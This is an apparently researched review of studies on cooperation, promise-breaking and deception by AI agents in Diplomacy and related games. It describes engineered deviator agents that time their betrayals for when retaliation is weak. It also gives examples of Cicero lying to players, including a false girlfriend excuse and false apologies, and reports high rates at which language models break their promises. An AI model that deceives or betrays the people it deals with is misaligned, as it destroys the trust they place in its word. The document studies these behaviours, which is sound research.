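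Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, first tested purpose-built agents that made binding agreements through formal proposals, then let some of them cheat. Later work uses ordinary language. Cicero, the program Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues present in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, negotiates with people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues) introduces software that lets general language models play the full game without special training. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in a large set of conversations between human players. The older agents are less realistic, but they make cheating much easier to study because an experimenter knows exactly when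 two of them have an agreement, whether one broke it and how the other will respond.

Kramár and colleagues started from agents that could play Diplomacy but not negotiate. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues had developed these agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* by training neural networks to imitate human players and then improving them by reinforcement learning. One network, the policy, gives the probability of choosing each set of orders in a given position. Another, the value function, estimates each player's chance of winning from that position.

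A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal sets of orders on a turn, so an agent can't examine them all. It samples some promising ones from its policy and samples what the other six players might do. For each combination, it works out the resulting position and uses the value function to estimate its chance of winning from there. It then chooses the orders with the highest average chance. It looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value function's estimate for everything after that.

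Kramár and colleagues stopped training these networks and added two methods of negotiating. In both, two players can make an agreement, called a contract, that covers only the coming turn. Contracts are action agreements, since they limit which moves the two players may make and transfer no payoff between them.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only agreement players can make is peace. A player breaks the peace if it tries to move into a province its partner occupies, enters or holds a supply centre its partner owns, or helps any other unit do any of these things. Peace takes effect when both players propose it, and one player can be at peace with several others at once. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn with no restrictions, then again with both players limited to peaceful moves. It proposes peace if its own average chance of winning is higher in the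 peaceful version. The agent can ignore its partner's interests because the partner makes the same calculation for itself.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, an agreement lists the exact order for every unit on both sides. Each agent may propose one such plan to each other agent. It then picks one plan from those it proposed or received, and two agents have an agreement only if they pick the same plan. A greedy proposal is likely to fail because the other agent can pick another agent's plan instead.

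### Splitting the benefit of a deal

The agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory, to find plans that a partner might accept. For each possible deal, the rule calculates how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, then multiplies the two gains. It selects the deal with the largest product. For example, if Red has a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal and Green has a 0.10 chance, each side's gain is the increase over that starting chance.

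| | Red's chance | Green's chance | Red's gain | Green's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attack led by Red | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Joint attack that splits the captures | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0012 |

The attack led by Red adds more in total, 0.08 compared with 0.07, but nearly all of the gain goes to Red. The rule selects the more even deal. Measuring Green's prospects in different units would not change this, because doubling all of Green's gains would double both products.

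Green might also do better by making a deal with a third player than by making none. If an agreement with Blue would give Green a 0.12 chance, Green would reject the attack led by Red, and its gain from the more even plan would shrink from 0.04 to 0.02. The agents account for such alternatives by simulating the bargaining between every pair of players and repeatedly updating their estimates of what each player could get from other deals.

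Kramár and colleagues then ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. The negotiators always kept their agreements. Their advantage grew as more players could negotiate, with each negotiator winning up to 2.49 times as often as each silent agent under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The gap may arise because Mutual Proposal only lets players agree to a simple peace, while Propose-Choose lets two players agree on a detailed plan to combine their units in an attack.

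These ratios can overstate how much negotiating helps an agent. The advantage should be greatest with six negotiators and one silent agent. If every game has exactly one winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven equally strong players would each win 14.3%, so each negotiator gains little, while the silent agent wins less than half as often as it would among equals.

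### What deviators gained

The negotiators treated every agreement as binding, although the rules of Diplomacy do not require players to keep agreements. Kramár and colleagues therefore introduced two deviators, which made agreements the same way but could break them.

A simple deviator chooses its orders as if it had never made the agreement. It doesn't look for ways to cheat its partner or even take into account that the partner will keep the agreement. It still gains an advantage, because only the partner has given up some of its options.

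A conditional deviator deliberately breaks an agreement whenever doing so gives it even slightly better prospects. It assumes that its partners will do what they agreed, finds its best orders given that assumption, and compares them with the best orders that would keep all its agreements. Players normally have to guess one another's orders because everyone moves at once. Under Propose-Choose, the deviator has a powerful advantage because an honest partner has already told it where each of the partner's units will go.

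Both kinds of deviator won significantly more often than the honest negotiators, and the conditional deviator won two to three times as often. A lone deviator that won three times as often as each of its six honest opponents would win a third of all games, and each opponent would win one in nine.

The honest agents were easy to exploit because they never learned from being cheated. After losing a supply centre to a false promise of peace, an agent would still consider the same promise from the same player on the next turn. Piche and colleagues' language models had a similar weakness after training on the sum of both players' rewards.

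Under Propose-Choose, breaking an agreement doesn't always harm the partner. The agreement fixes every order, so a player that changes the order of one distant fleet has broken it, even if the change doesn't affect the partner. Breaking a peace agreement is more clearly hostile, because it means entering the partner's territory, holding one of its supply centres, or helping someone else do so.

### Ignoring a deviator or fighting it

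Kramár and colleagues gave some honest agents one of two responses to a broken agreement. Both responses last until the end of the game. An agent responds only to players that have broken an agreement with it, so reputation plays no role in this experiment, but a deviator that cheats everyone will soon have every other player against it.

Kramár and colleagues call the agents with the milder response binary negotiators. These agents refuse all further agreements with the deviator and keep choosing moves for their own benefit. Like grim trigger, they never forgive, but they never punish anyone by mistake because they carry out their orders exactly and see exactly what others did.

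Sanctioning agents go further and try to reduce the deviator's chance of winning. They rank their possible moves by

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

where α sets how much weight they give to hurting the deviator. At α = 0 they pursue only their own victory, and as α grows very large they care only about making the deviator lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. If several players have broken agreements with the same agent, it subtracts all their chances of winning.

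To see how this changes an agent's choice, suppose it can either capture an unclaimed supply centre or attack the deviator.

| | Own chance | Deviator's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the unclaimed centre | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Attack the deviator | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

At α = 0 the agent captures the centre, and at α = 1 it attacks. The attack lowers its own chance by 0.02 and the deviator's by 0.08, so the two options score the same when α is 0.02/0.08, or one quarter. At α = 1, an agent will give up as much as one percentage point of its own chance to lower the deviator's by one point. The public goods experiments fixed how much an agent gave up to punish, but in Diplomacy that amount depends on the position, and an agent with no units near the deviator may have no way to punish it.

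In this example, if the seven players' chances add up to 1, the other five players gain a combined 0.10 from the attack without giving up anything. They are in the same position as contributors who let others pay for fines.

A grudge also affects the sanctioning agent's later agreements. When it considers peace with another player or chooses between proposed plans, it rates deals more highly if they would hurt the deviator. Agents cheated by the same player are therefore more likely to make agreements that work against that player, although none of them has a rule for forming an alliance.

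### How many defenders it takes

Kramár and colleagues tested each response against conditional deviators, with anything from one to six deviators among the seven players.

| Response to a broken agreement | Result against conditional deviators |
|---|---|
| None | Deviators win two to three times as often |
| Refuse further agreements | Deviators have a much smaller advantage or lose it; they may still win more often when few players respond this way |
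| Refuse agreements and sanction | Deviators win much less often when sanctioning agents outnumber them |

In a seven-player game, a single deviator playing against six sanctioning agents soon has up to six opponents willing to sacrifice some of their own chances to stop it. When six of the players are deviators, the only sanctioning agent has to divide its efforts among as many as six targets and has no honest partner to cooperate with, while the deviators can keep exploiting whatever agreements they make.

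Defensive agents behave exactly like the original negotiators until someone breaks an agreement with them, so they keep the benefits of negotiating with one another. Refusing to negotiate with anybody would also protect an agent from false promises, but the agent would lose those benefits.

Conditional deviators are rather careless opponents, however. They break an agreement for the slightest immediate gain, often early in the game, and then face retaliation for the rest of it. This is almost inevitable because they choose moves using a value function that came from games without communication, where players had no agreements to lose and faced no retaliation for breaking them. Its estimates therefore leave out most of what a deviator loses by being caught.

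### A deviator that waits for its moment

A more careful deviator might do better, so Kramár and colleagues built one that could adjust its timing. This learned deviator keeps all its agreements until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking an agreement is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like a conditional deviator.

The gain is the difference in its estimated chance of winning between its best available orders and its best honest ones. The danger of retaliation is harder to measure. The learned deviator looks at the position it expects after cheating and finds the strongest player with which it has an agreement. Its measure of danger is the smaller of two numbers:

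- that partner's chance of winning
- the combined chance of all players other than the deviator and that partner

Some invented positions show why it needs both numbers.

| Expected position after cheating | Deviator | Strongest partner | Everyone else | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Partner nearly beaten | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Two-player race | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

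Cheating a partner that is nearly beaten is fairly safe because it has little left to fight with. In a two-player race, the partner is strong, but it already has every reason to stop the deviator and can't become much more hostile. Cheating is most dangerous in an open game, where the partner is strong enough to do damage and would otherwise have pursued other goals.

Kramár and colleagues tested a grid of threshold pairs, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair with one deviator against six sanctioning agents. They kept the pair with which the deviator won most often. The table shows how a deviator using that pair behaved under each protocol.

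| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a sanctioning agent, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The deviator that did best against these opponents was almost completely honest. When it broke an agreement, it did so more than four fifths of the way through the game, when the other players had less chance to punish it. Kramár and colleagues point out that human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

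The agent's designers decided that it would be honest up to some point and treacherous afterwards, and that it would consider only the immediate gain and the danger of retaliation. But they didn't decide when that point would come. The best setting on the grid could have been a low threshold for cheating, and against opponents that never retaliate it presumably would have been. Late betrayal is therefore a real result of the experiment, though the agent could choose only from a narrow range of strategies.

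The learned deviator wins 53% of games after a betrayal, while the average for a player in a seven-player game is about 14%. This difference doesn't prove that betrayal helps so much, because the deviator waits until its partners are weak or only one serious rival remains. By then it is usually already doing well, and it would have won many of those games without breaking an agreement.

The advantage over all games is a better guide, and it is tiny. If every game has one winner, a deviator that wins 1.7% more often than each sanctioning agent wins about 14.5% of games, while each sanctioning agent wins 14.25%. That is roughly one extra win in 400 games. The advantage may not be real, because on a rough calculation chance alone could move the ratio of win rates by almost 3% either way over 40,000 games, and choosing the best result from a grid tends to favour lucky results.

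A high share of agreements kept can also be misleading, because these agents make a new agreement almost every turn and a single broken one can decide the game. Under Propose-Choose, a player can have at most one agreement per turn, or 110 in a game of 110 turns. A player that kept 99.7% of those 110 would still break about one agreement every three games.

Deviators won two or three times as often as agents that never responded to broken agreements, but the best deviator found against six sanctioning agents won only slightly more often than they did. Kramár and colleagues tuned that deviator only against sanctioning agents, so their result doesn't show whether refusing further agreements would have made it keep its agreements as often.

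### Honest, but not quite stable

The experiment tests the effects of sanctioning once it is built into the agents. The designers wrote the rule for retaliation, chose α and kept the networks fixed, so the agents could not learn to punish or to stop punishing. The public goods experiments with language models gave very mixed results on whether agents take up punishment on their own.

Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if sanctioning agents could change their behaviour. They concluded that a population of these agents is near equilibrium but not at it, so one agent can gain slightly by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

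An agent can gain by becoming a learned deviator, which learns when to break agreements. The estimated benefit is only 1% or 2%, but agents that keep learning will tend to pursue even a small advantage, and as more of them cheat, there is more cheating to punish.

Agents can also gain by giving up sanctions. As the worked example showed, attacking a deviator can lower the attacker's own chance of winning while most of the benefit goes to bystanders. An agent that quietly stopped sanctioning would avoid this loss and still be protected by the other five. The learned deviator couldn't exploit the change immediately, because it chose its thresholds in advance and can't tell which opponents would retaliate. But if many agents stopped, a deviator tuned against the new population could cheat earlier and more often.

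A long period of honesty would not necessarily make sanctioning more secure. While nobody breaks an agreement, an agent that is ready to punish plays exactly like one that isn't and wins just as often, so agents would not learn from the results of those games to stay ready to punish.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, carrying out grim trigger's threat is also the injured player's best move. A sanctioning agent at α = 1, however, may pass up a better move for itself in order to punish a deviator. Its threat deters deviators because it was designed to always punish them.

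Bachrach and Kramár warn that these incentives could gradually erode cooperation, and they suggest having the same agents play several games together or adding a reputation system. An agent that broke an agreement on turn 93 of 110 would then face consequences in the next game as well as in the remaining 17 turns.

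## How does Diplomacy differ from a repeated game?

The learned deviator that Kramár and colleagues tuned against sanctioning agents typically kept its word for 80 or 90 turns before breaking it. Waiting that long would make no sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a constant continuation probability, because if defecting against a cooperative partner is worthwhile in round 90, it would have been just as worthwhile in round 1. The delay makes sense in Diplomacy because it is a temporally extended game, meaning one long game in which each move changes the position from which the players make the next.

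| | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the position carry over? | No, only the record of past moves | Yes, each turn starts where the last one ended |
| Are the stakes constant? | Yes | No, they depend on the board |
| Can a victim still retaliate? | Yes, in any later round | Only if it has units within reach, or allies that do |
| How does the game end? | With the same chance after every round, or after a fixed number | When one player holds 18 of the 34 supply centres, or the survivors agree to a draw |
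| Is one side's gain another's loss? | No, both gain from cooperating | Yes, across all seven players, though two allies can gain together |
| Who can form an alliance? | Only the two players | Any group of the seven |

### When breaking a promise pays

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, defecting against a grim-trigger partner gains 1 point now and loses an expected 4 points later. This gain and loss are the same in every round of mutual cooperation because the payoffs and the chance of another round never change.

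Changing the stakes in a single round is enough to upset this. Suppose one round is worth five times as much as the others. An agent that defects in that round gains 5 points and still loses only 4 later, so a self-interested agent defects, even though its partner can retaliate as strongly as before. The two agents could plan for this by agreeing to overlook any defection in the high-stakes round and to cooperate again afterwards. The next round offers the same payoffs as before, so they lose nothing by starting again.

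Diplomacy players can't start again so easily. A player that loses two supply centres also has to give up two units, and forgiving the betrayal doesn't bring them back. The gain from breaking a promise and the later loss both depend on where the units stand. The Diplomacy figures in this table are invented and show changes in the player's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Later loss | Better choice |
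|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, any round | 1 point | 4 points | Keep it |
| Diplomacy, early, with a strong ally | 2 | 8 | Keep it |
| Diplomacy, after the ally moves its armies away from the shared border | 7 | 9 | Keep it |
| Diplomacy, late, with the ally down to two units | 10 | 3 | Break it |

A player that cares only about winning may therefore keep its word for most of the game and break it once the gain is large and the victim is weak. Its character and goal need not have changed. The betrayal can even bring no later loss, since a player that takes its eighteenth centre from an ally wins, and the game ends before anyone can retaliate. Leibo and colleagues' grid game Gathering had a milder version of this, because an agent that hit its rival twice removed it from the game for a while.

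Diplomacy players can also change the stakes. If the ally in the last row of the table had kept one army on the border, and this cut the gain from attacking it to 2, breaking the promise would no longer be worthwhile. The ally can't use that army elsewhere, but the defense works without any threat of revenge. An agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such move and can only respond to a defection after it happens.

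Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector around calculations of this kind. For each proposal, it estimates three quantities from the board:

- the bait, which is how much better off the recipient would be by accepting, if the proposer kept its word
- the switch, which is how much the recipient would lose if it accepted and the proposer then did something else
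- the edge, which is how much the proposer would gain from the recipient's acceptance while following its own plan

In one example, France believes Italy's promise to move into Munich and leaves Burgundy poorly defended. France loses Burgundy to Germany and then loses Marseilles.

The data came from 12 human games, in which players labelled 842 of their own 17,289 messages as lies. The detector combined the three estimates with the wording of each message, and 95% of the test messages it flagged were lies. When a language model judged the messages directly, it flagged nearly half of them. The detector's result gives some support to the idea that people lie when the board makes lying profitable, but the detector also used the text, and its precision doesn't show how many lies it missed.

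The changing-stakes argument has not been proved for Diplomacy. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the game can unfold in about 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, compared with 10¹²³ for chess, so nobody can work out its equilibria as they can for the prisoner's dilemma. They also suggest that their learned deviator and human players both betray late because Diplomacy's designer made betrayal profitable when the victim would struggle to respond. Other long relationships may not have that feature. For example, a supplier that depends on one customer may grow more vulnerable to retaliation over the years.

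### Honesty doesn't enlarge the prize

Two agents that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma earn twice as much as two that always defect. Diplomacy's seven players have no such surplus to share, because each wins one game in seven on average whether they all keep every agreement or all cheat. They can't all do better by cooperating, so the full game isn't a social dilemma when judged by wins alone. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes the standard game as zero-sum, argues that it rewards deception, betrayal and collusion, and proposes a variant for research on cooperation.

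Two players can still benefit from being honest with each other. Allies that trust each other can leave their shared border undefended and use those troops to attack a third player. Their cooperation harms that player, much as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs harmed customers by keeping prices high. The cooperation that researchers observe in Diplomacy always helps some players at the expense of others, so more of it isn't necessarily better for the group.

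The other players also affect how much a player loses by betraying another. A victim with two units left can do little by itself, but it may convince a stronger neighbour that the betrayer will attack it next. Every player also has a reason to oppose whoever is closest to 18 centres, whether or not that player has cheated anyone. A player that wins by keeping its promises may therefore face much the same coalition as one that wins by breaking them, which weakens the deterrent. A two-player repeated game has none of these third-party effects. It can also support a fully stable cooperative equilibrium, whereas Kramár and colleagues found that their sanctioning population was only close to such an equilibrium.

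### A shared pool as an intermediate case

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which keeps the simple choices of a repeated game but carries the position over from one round to the next. Language-model agents share a resource that grows back unless they take too much of it. The setting is a fishing lake, a pasture, or a river that factories pollute.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the pool holds up to 100 units. Each agent privately chooses how many to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents with a full pool can take 10 units each in every round, because the 50 units they leave grow back to 100. If they do this for 11 rounds and share the whole pool in the twelfth, each gets 130 units, compared with 20 if they empty the pool in the first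 round.

Suppose one agent takes 30 units while the other four take 10 each. The remaining 30 units grow to 60. To refill the pool, the group has to leave 50 of them, so each agent can harvest 2 units in the next round instead of 10. The greedy agent gains 20 units and then loses 8, and each of the others loses 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector loses nothing later unless its partner chooses to respond. Here everyone loses later because the stock is smaller, although in this example the loss is too small to deter the agent that caused it.

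The greedy agent could also take all 60 units that the others leave, which ends the game. This yields more than taking 10 a round and sharing the pool at the end, but only when four or fewer rounds remain, counting the current one. Agents that know when the game ends therefore face this risk in its last third, and an agent that expects another to take everything in round 9 has a reason to do so in round 8.

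The state of the pool also matters, but in the opposite direction from the strength of a Diplomacy ally. Cheating a weak ally is safe because the ally suffers the damage, while overusing a depleted pool is dangerous because the cheat needs the pool too. When the pool is full and an agent takes 3 units too many, the group loses 6 units in the next round. When the pool holds only 10 units, the group can take 5 and keep the stock steady. If one agent then takes 3 extra, the remaining 2 units grow to 4, the pool collapses, and everyone, including that agent, loses all future harvests.

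Retaliation is harder in a group than in a pair. An agent that responds to overfishing by taking more fish also depletes the pool for the honest agents. Contributors in the public goods game face the same problem.

Agents can do poorly in GovSim without meaning to exploit each other, because they may not foresee how their harvest will affect the resource, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests. One version in that study includes a warning in the prompt that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. An agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't need to make such a forecast, because its payoffs are the same in every round. Versions of GovSim also differ in what agents can say to each other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets them talk freely between harvests, while *Theory of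 Scene* removes both the talking and the warning. A model might therefore exhaust the resource in one version and preserve it in another.

### Cicero's design and its claim to honesty

Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues built at Meta, chooses a set of moves, and a language model then writes messages in ordinary English to fit them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cicero's developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of human games and trained it to write messages that reflected the moves it expected to make. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

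Park and colleagues dispute both descriptions. They distinguish two requirements of an honest commitment: the speaker must be sincere when making it and must then carry it out. Cicero's training targeted the first requirement. A program can describe its current plan truthfully and still break every promise if it later changes the plan.

The evidence comes from game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. In another example, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to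 betray it. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The attack on Russia is hard to reconcile with the claim that Cicero never backstabs. The evidence that Cicero planned the attack in advance is weaker, because it comes from the order of the messages rather than a record of Cicero's plans. Jonathan May, who helped run a later study of Cicero, doubts that its messages reveal much about those plans. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he calls the messages "garbage" that imitates things Diplomacy players have said before. Such imitation would explain Cicero's mention of a girlfriend, and perhaps some of the apparent scheming.

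Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives a different account in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. He says its messages generally matched its plans. When Cicero planned to attack a player, it generated candidate messages that were honest about the attack, but a filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt its position, so Cicero went silent. After making a move that would annoy a player it still planned to work with, it often apologised in the next turn and said it hadn't seen that player's message in time. The excuse worked well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

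This is one team member's recollection, but it shows how an agent can betray a partner by staying silent, without stating a false plan or breaking a promise. The apology, however, is false, and it makes retaliation less likely.

Betrayal doesn't require language. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without messages. It took one of his home centres, then seemed to offer peace by repeatedly using its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. In terms of the changing-stakes argument, his trust had raised the gain from betrayal and lowered his ability to respond.

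### How often Cicero broke its word

Transcripts can show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that at least one opponent was a program. Their software translated messages into moves and flagged a broken commitment whenever a player said it would make a move and then didn't.

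| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments flagged | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Each copy of Cicero had about 1.3 flagged commitments per game and each person had about 1.4, a very small difference. The percentages make Cicero look more honest than the people it played because they are shares of all messages, most of which promise nothing, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did.

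The detector is also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It looks back only one message, and it misses broken alliances when the messages don't mention a specific move, which include some of the behaviour that Park and colleagues object to. So Cicero may have kept nearly all its small commitments and still have betrayed people when it mattered. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report when Cicero broke its commitments or how much it gained each time, so we can't tell from their data whether it saved betrayals for profitable moments.

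People trusted Cicero less than its record justified. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. They also admitted that about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies (273 messages), compared with about 2.0% of their messages to one another (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges. That explanation fits the idea that fear of retaliation keeps people honest, although people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine.

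Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 places, and players of average strength in those places would have won about 14. Talking seems to have contributed little. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, and the margin of error included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained much more from negotiating, but their agreements were binding and precise. Since Cicero would probably have won most of its games without saying anything, its success isn't evidence that either honesty or deception helps a player win.

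### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a planning program and a large collection of human games. Duffy and colleagues instead describe the board in text and let ordinary language models play. Each model keeps a private diary and a record of which players it regards as allies or enemies. In the main tests, one model played France, a small model called Devstral played the other six powers, and the game ended no later than the game year 1925.

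Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in a message, and another judged whether the next set of orders kept it. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

| Broken promises, by type | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
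| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| To defend or not attack | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Kimi broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini did, mainly because it broke promises to leave others alone two to three times as often. Kimi also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

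Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that the models understand which promises would put them at a strategic disadvantage, since all four mostly broke the promises that would have limited them most. Incompetence could produce the same pattern. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and support orders failed especially often. When a model can't produce a valid order, the program makes the unit stay where it is. Staying put breaks a promise to support or attack but keeps a promise not to interfere. Under one early prompt, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders told units to stay put, so it would have kept many peaceful promises without trying.

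The judging adds more uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of the same 50 messages at different settings and found 84% agreement. They don't report a comparison with human judges.

These rates are far higher than Cicero's, but they are shares of promises, while Cicero's are shares of messages, so the two can't be compared directly. The learned deviator, which broke 0.2% or 0.3% of its agreements, is a better comparison. A player that breaks a third to a half of its promises isn't saving betrayal for one decisive moment. Duffy and colleagues describe sophisticated betrayal timing, but they report broken promises by type, not by the turn, the gain or the strength of the victim. They found that models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often. This fits the changing-stakes argument, since neighbours have territory within reach, but it also fits the incompetence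 explanation if most of the difficult promises concern neighbours.

Relationships may also affect how models play. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, it kept commitments that a player interested only in winning would have dropped. But the scores don't show which attacks o3 decided against.

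In the second test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral Small was the only model Turkey tried to persuade, and the test measured its stated attitude rather than its moves. Still, if an apology can repair relations, as it did for Cicero, then an agent loses less by betraying another than it would if the other never forgave.

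### What should carry over from repeated games

Agents should need some response to cheating in both kinds of game, because partners that never react invite exploitation. This happened to Kramár and colleagues' honest negotiators and to Piche and colleagues' fully cooperative models. A foreseeable end should also encourage defection in both. GPT-5 defected in the last of ten announced rounds, and the learned deviator did not deviate until more than four fifths of the game had passed. Diplomacy has no announced last turn, but players can see the end coming as somebody approaches 18 centres.

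Specific strategies and thresholds from repeated games are unlikely to carry over to Diplomacy. The rule that cooperation needs a δ of at least one half comes from one set of payoffs, and Diplomacy's payoffs change every turn. Tit-for-tat relies on returning a loss of the same size, which a player can't do without units near the defector. Forgiveness is also riskier in Diplomacy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that resumes cooperation after mutual defection risks a point or two if its partner defects again. A Diplomacy player that leaves its border open a second time may lose the armies it would need to respond to a third attack.

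It is unclear whether models' insensitivity to incentives would carry over to Diplomacy. In Pal and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy however large the gain from defecting was. A model that behaved this way in Diplomacy might keep its promises even after betrayal became profitable, which would make it a safer ally than the theory predicts but also easier to exploit. But Pal and colleagues never changed the stakes during a game, so the models they tested never faced a sudden temptation to defect after a long period of cooperation.

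A record of honesty is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness in Diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent could gain by defecting in every round, so 100 rounds of cooperation show that it resisted the same temptation 100 times. An agent may keep 100 agreements in Diplomacy without ever having had much to gain by breaking one. Even among simple repeated games, Shi and colleagues' models kept their word far more often in some than in others. A potential ally would learn more from how the agent acted on the few turns when it could have profited from a betrayal.

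## Which arrangements bring self-interested agents to cooperate?

Kramár and colleagues' learned deviator kept its agreements as long as it could expect to do worse by breaking them. A designer can therefore leave agents' goals alone and change the rules so that agents do better by cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four such rule changes with the same set of language models. Agents could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their choice to a mediator, or sign a contract to pay each other based on their actions.

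### Four dilemmas, six models

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game with three players, and two other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming one less than the other player earns one point more than matching them, so two players who keep applying this reasoning both end up naming 2, although they would get 5 points each if both named 5.

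In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more money in a partner's business. The partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if the investor invests more and the partner shares, and 4 if the investor doesn't invest more and the partner doesn't share. If the investor invests more and the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

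The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with extended reasoning and one without. The prompts gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and told each model to maximise its own points. With no arrangement in place, the newer models defected almost every time. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had linked free riding to reasoning models. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

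### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for every player that delegates to it, following a plan the players know in advance. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player that delegates alone. The table gives the agent's own points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
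|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns an agent less than defecting, because the mediator cooperates for the agent only when it is also cooperating for the partner. If the partner delegates too, delegating earns a point more. If the mediator also cooperated for an agent that delegated alone, the partner could defect and collect 3 points.

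In CoopEval, the agents designed the mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a plan and voted for every plan it approved of, and the plan with the most votes took effect. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made universal delegation an equilibrium. That share was about 22% lower in the other two games.

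### Signing a payment contract

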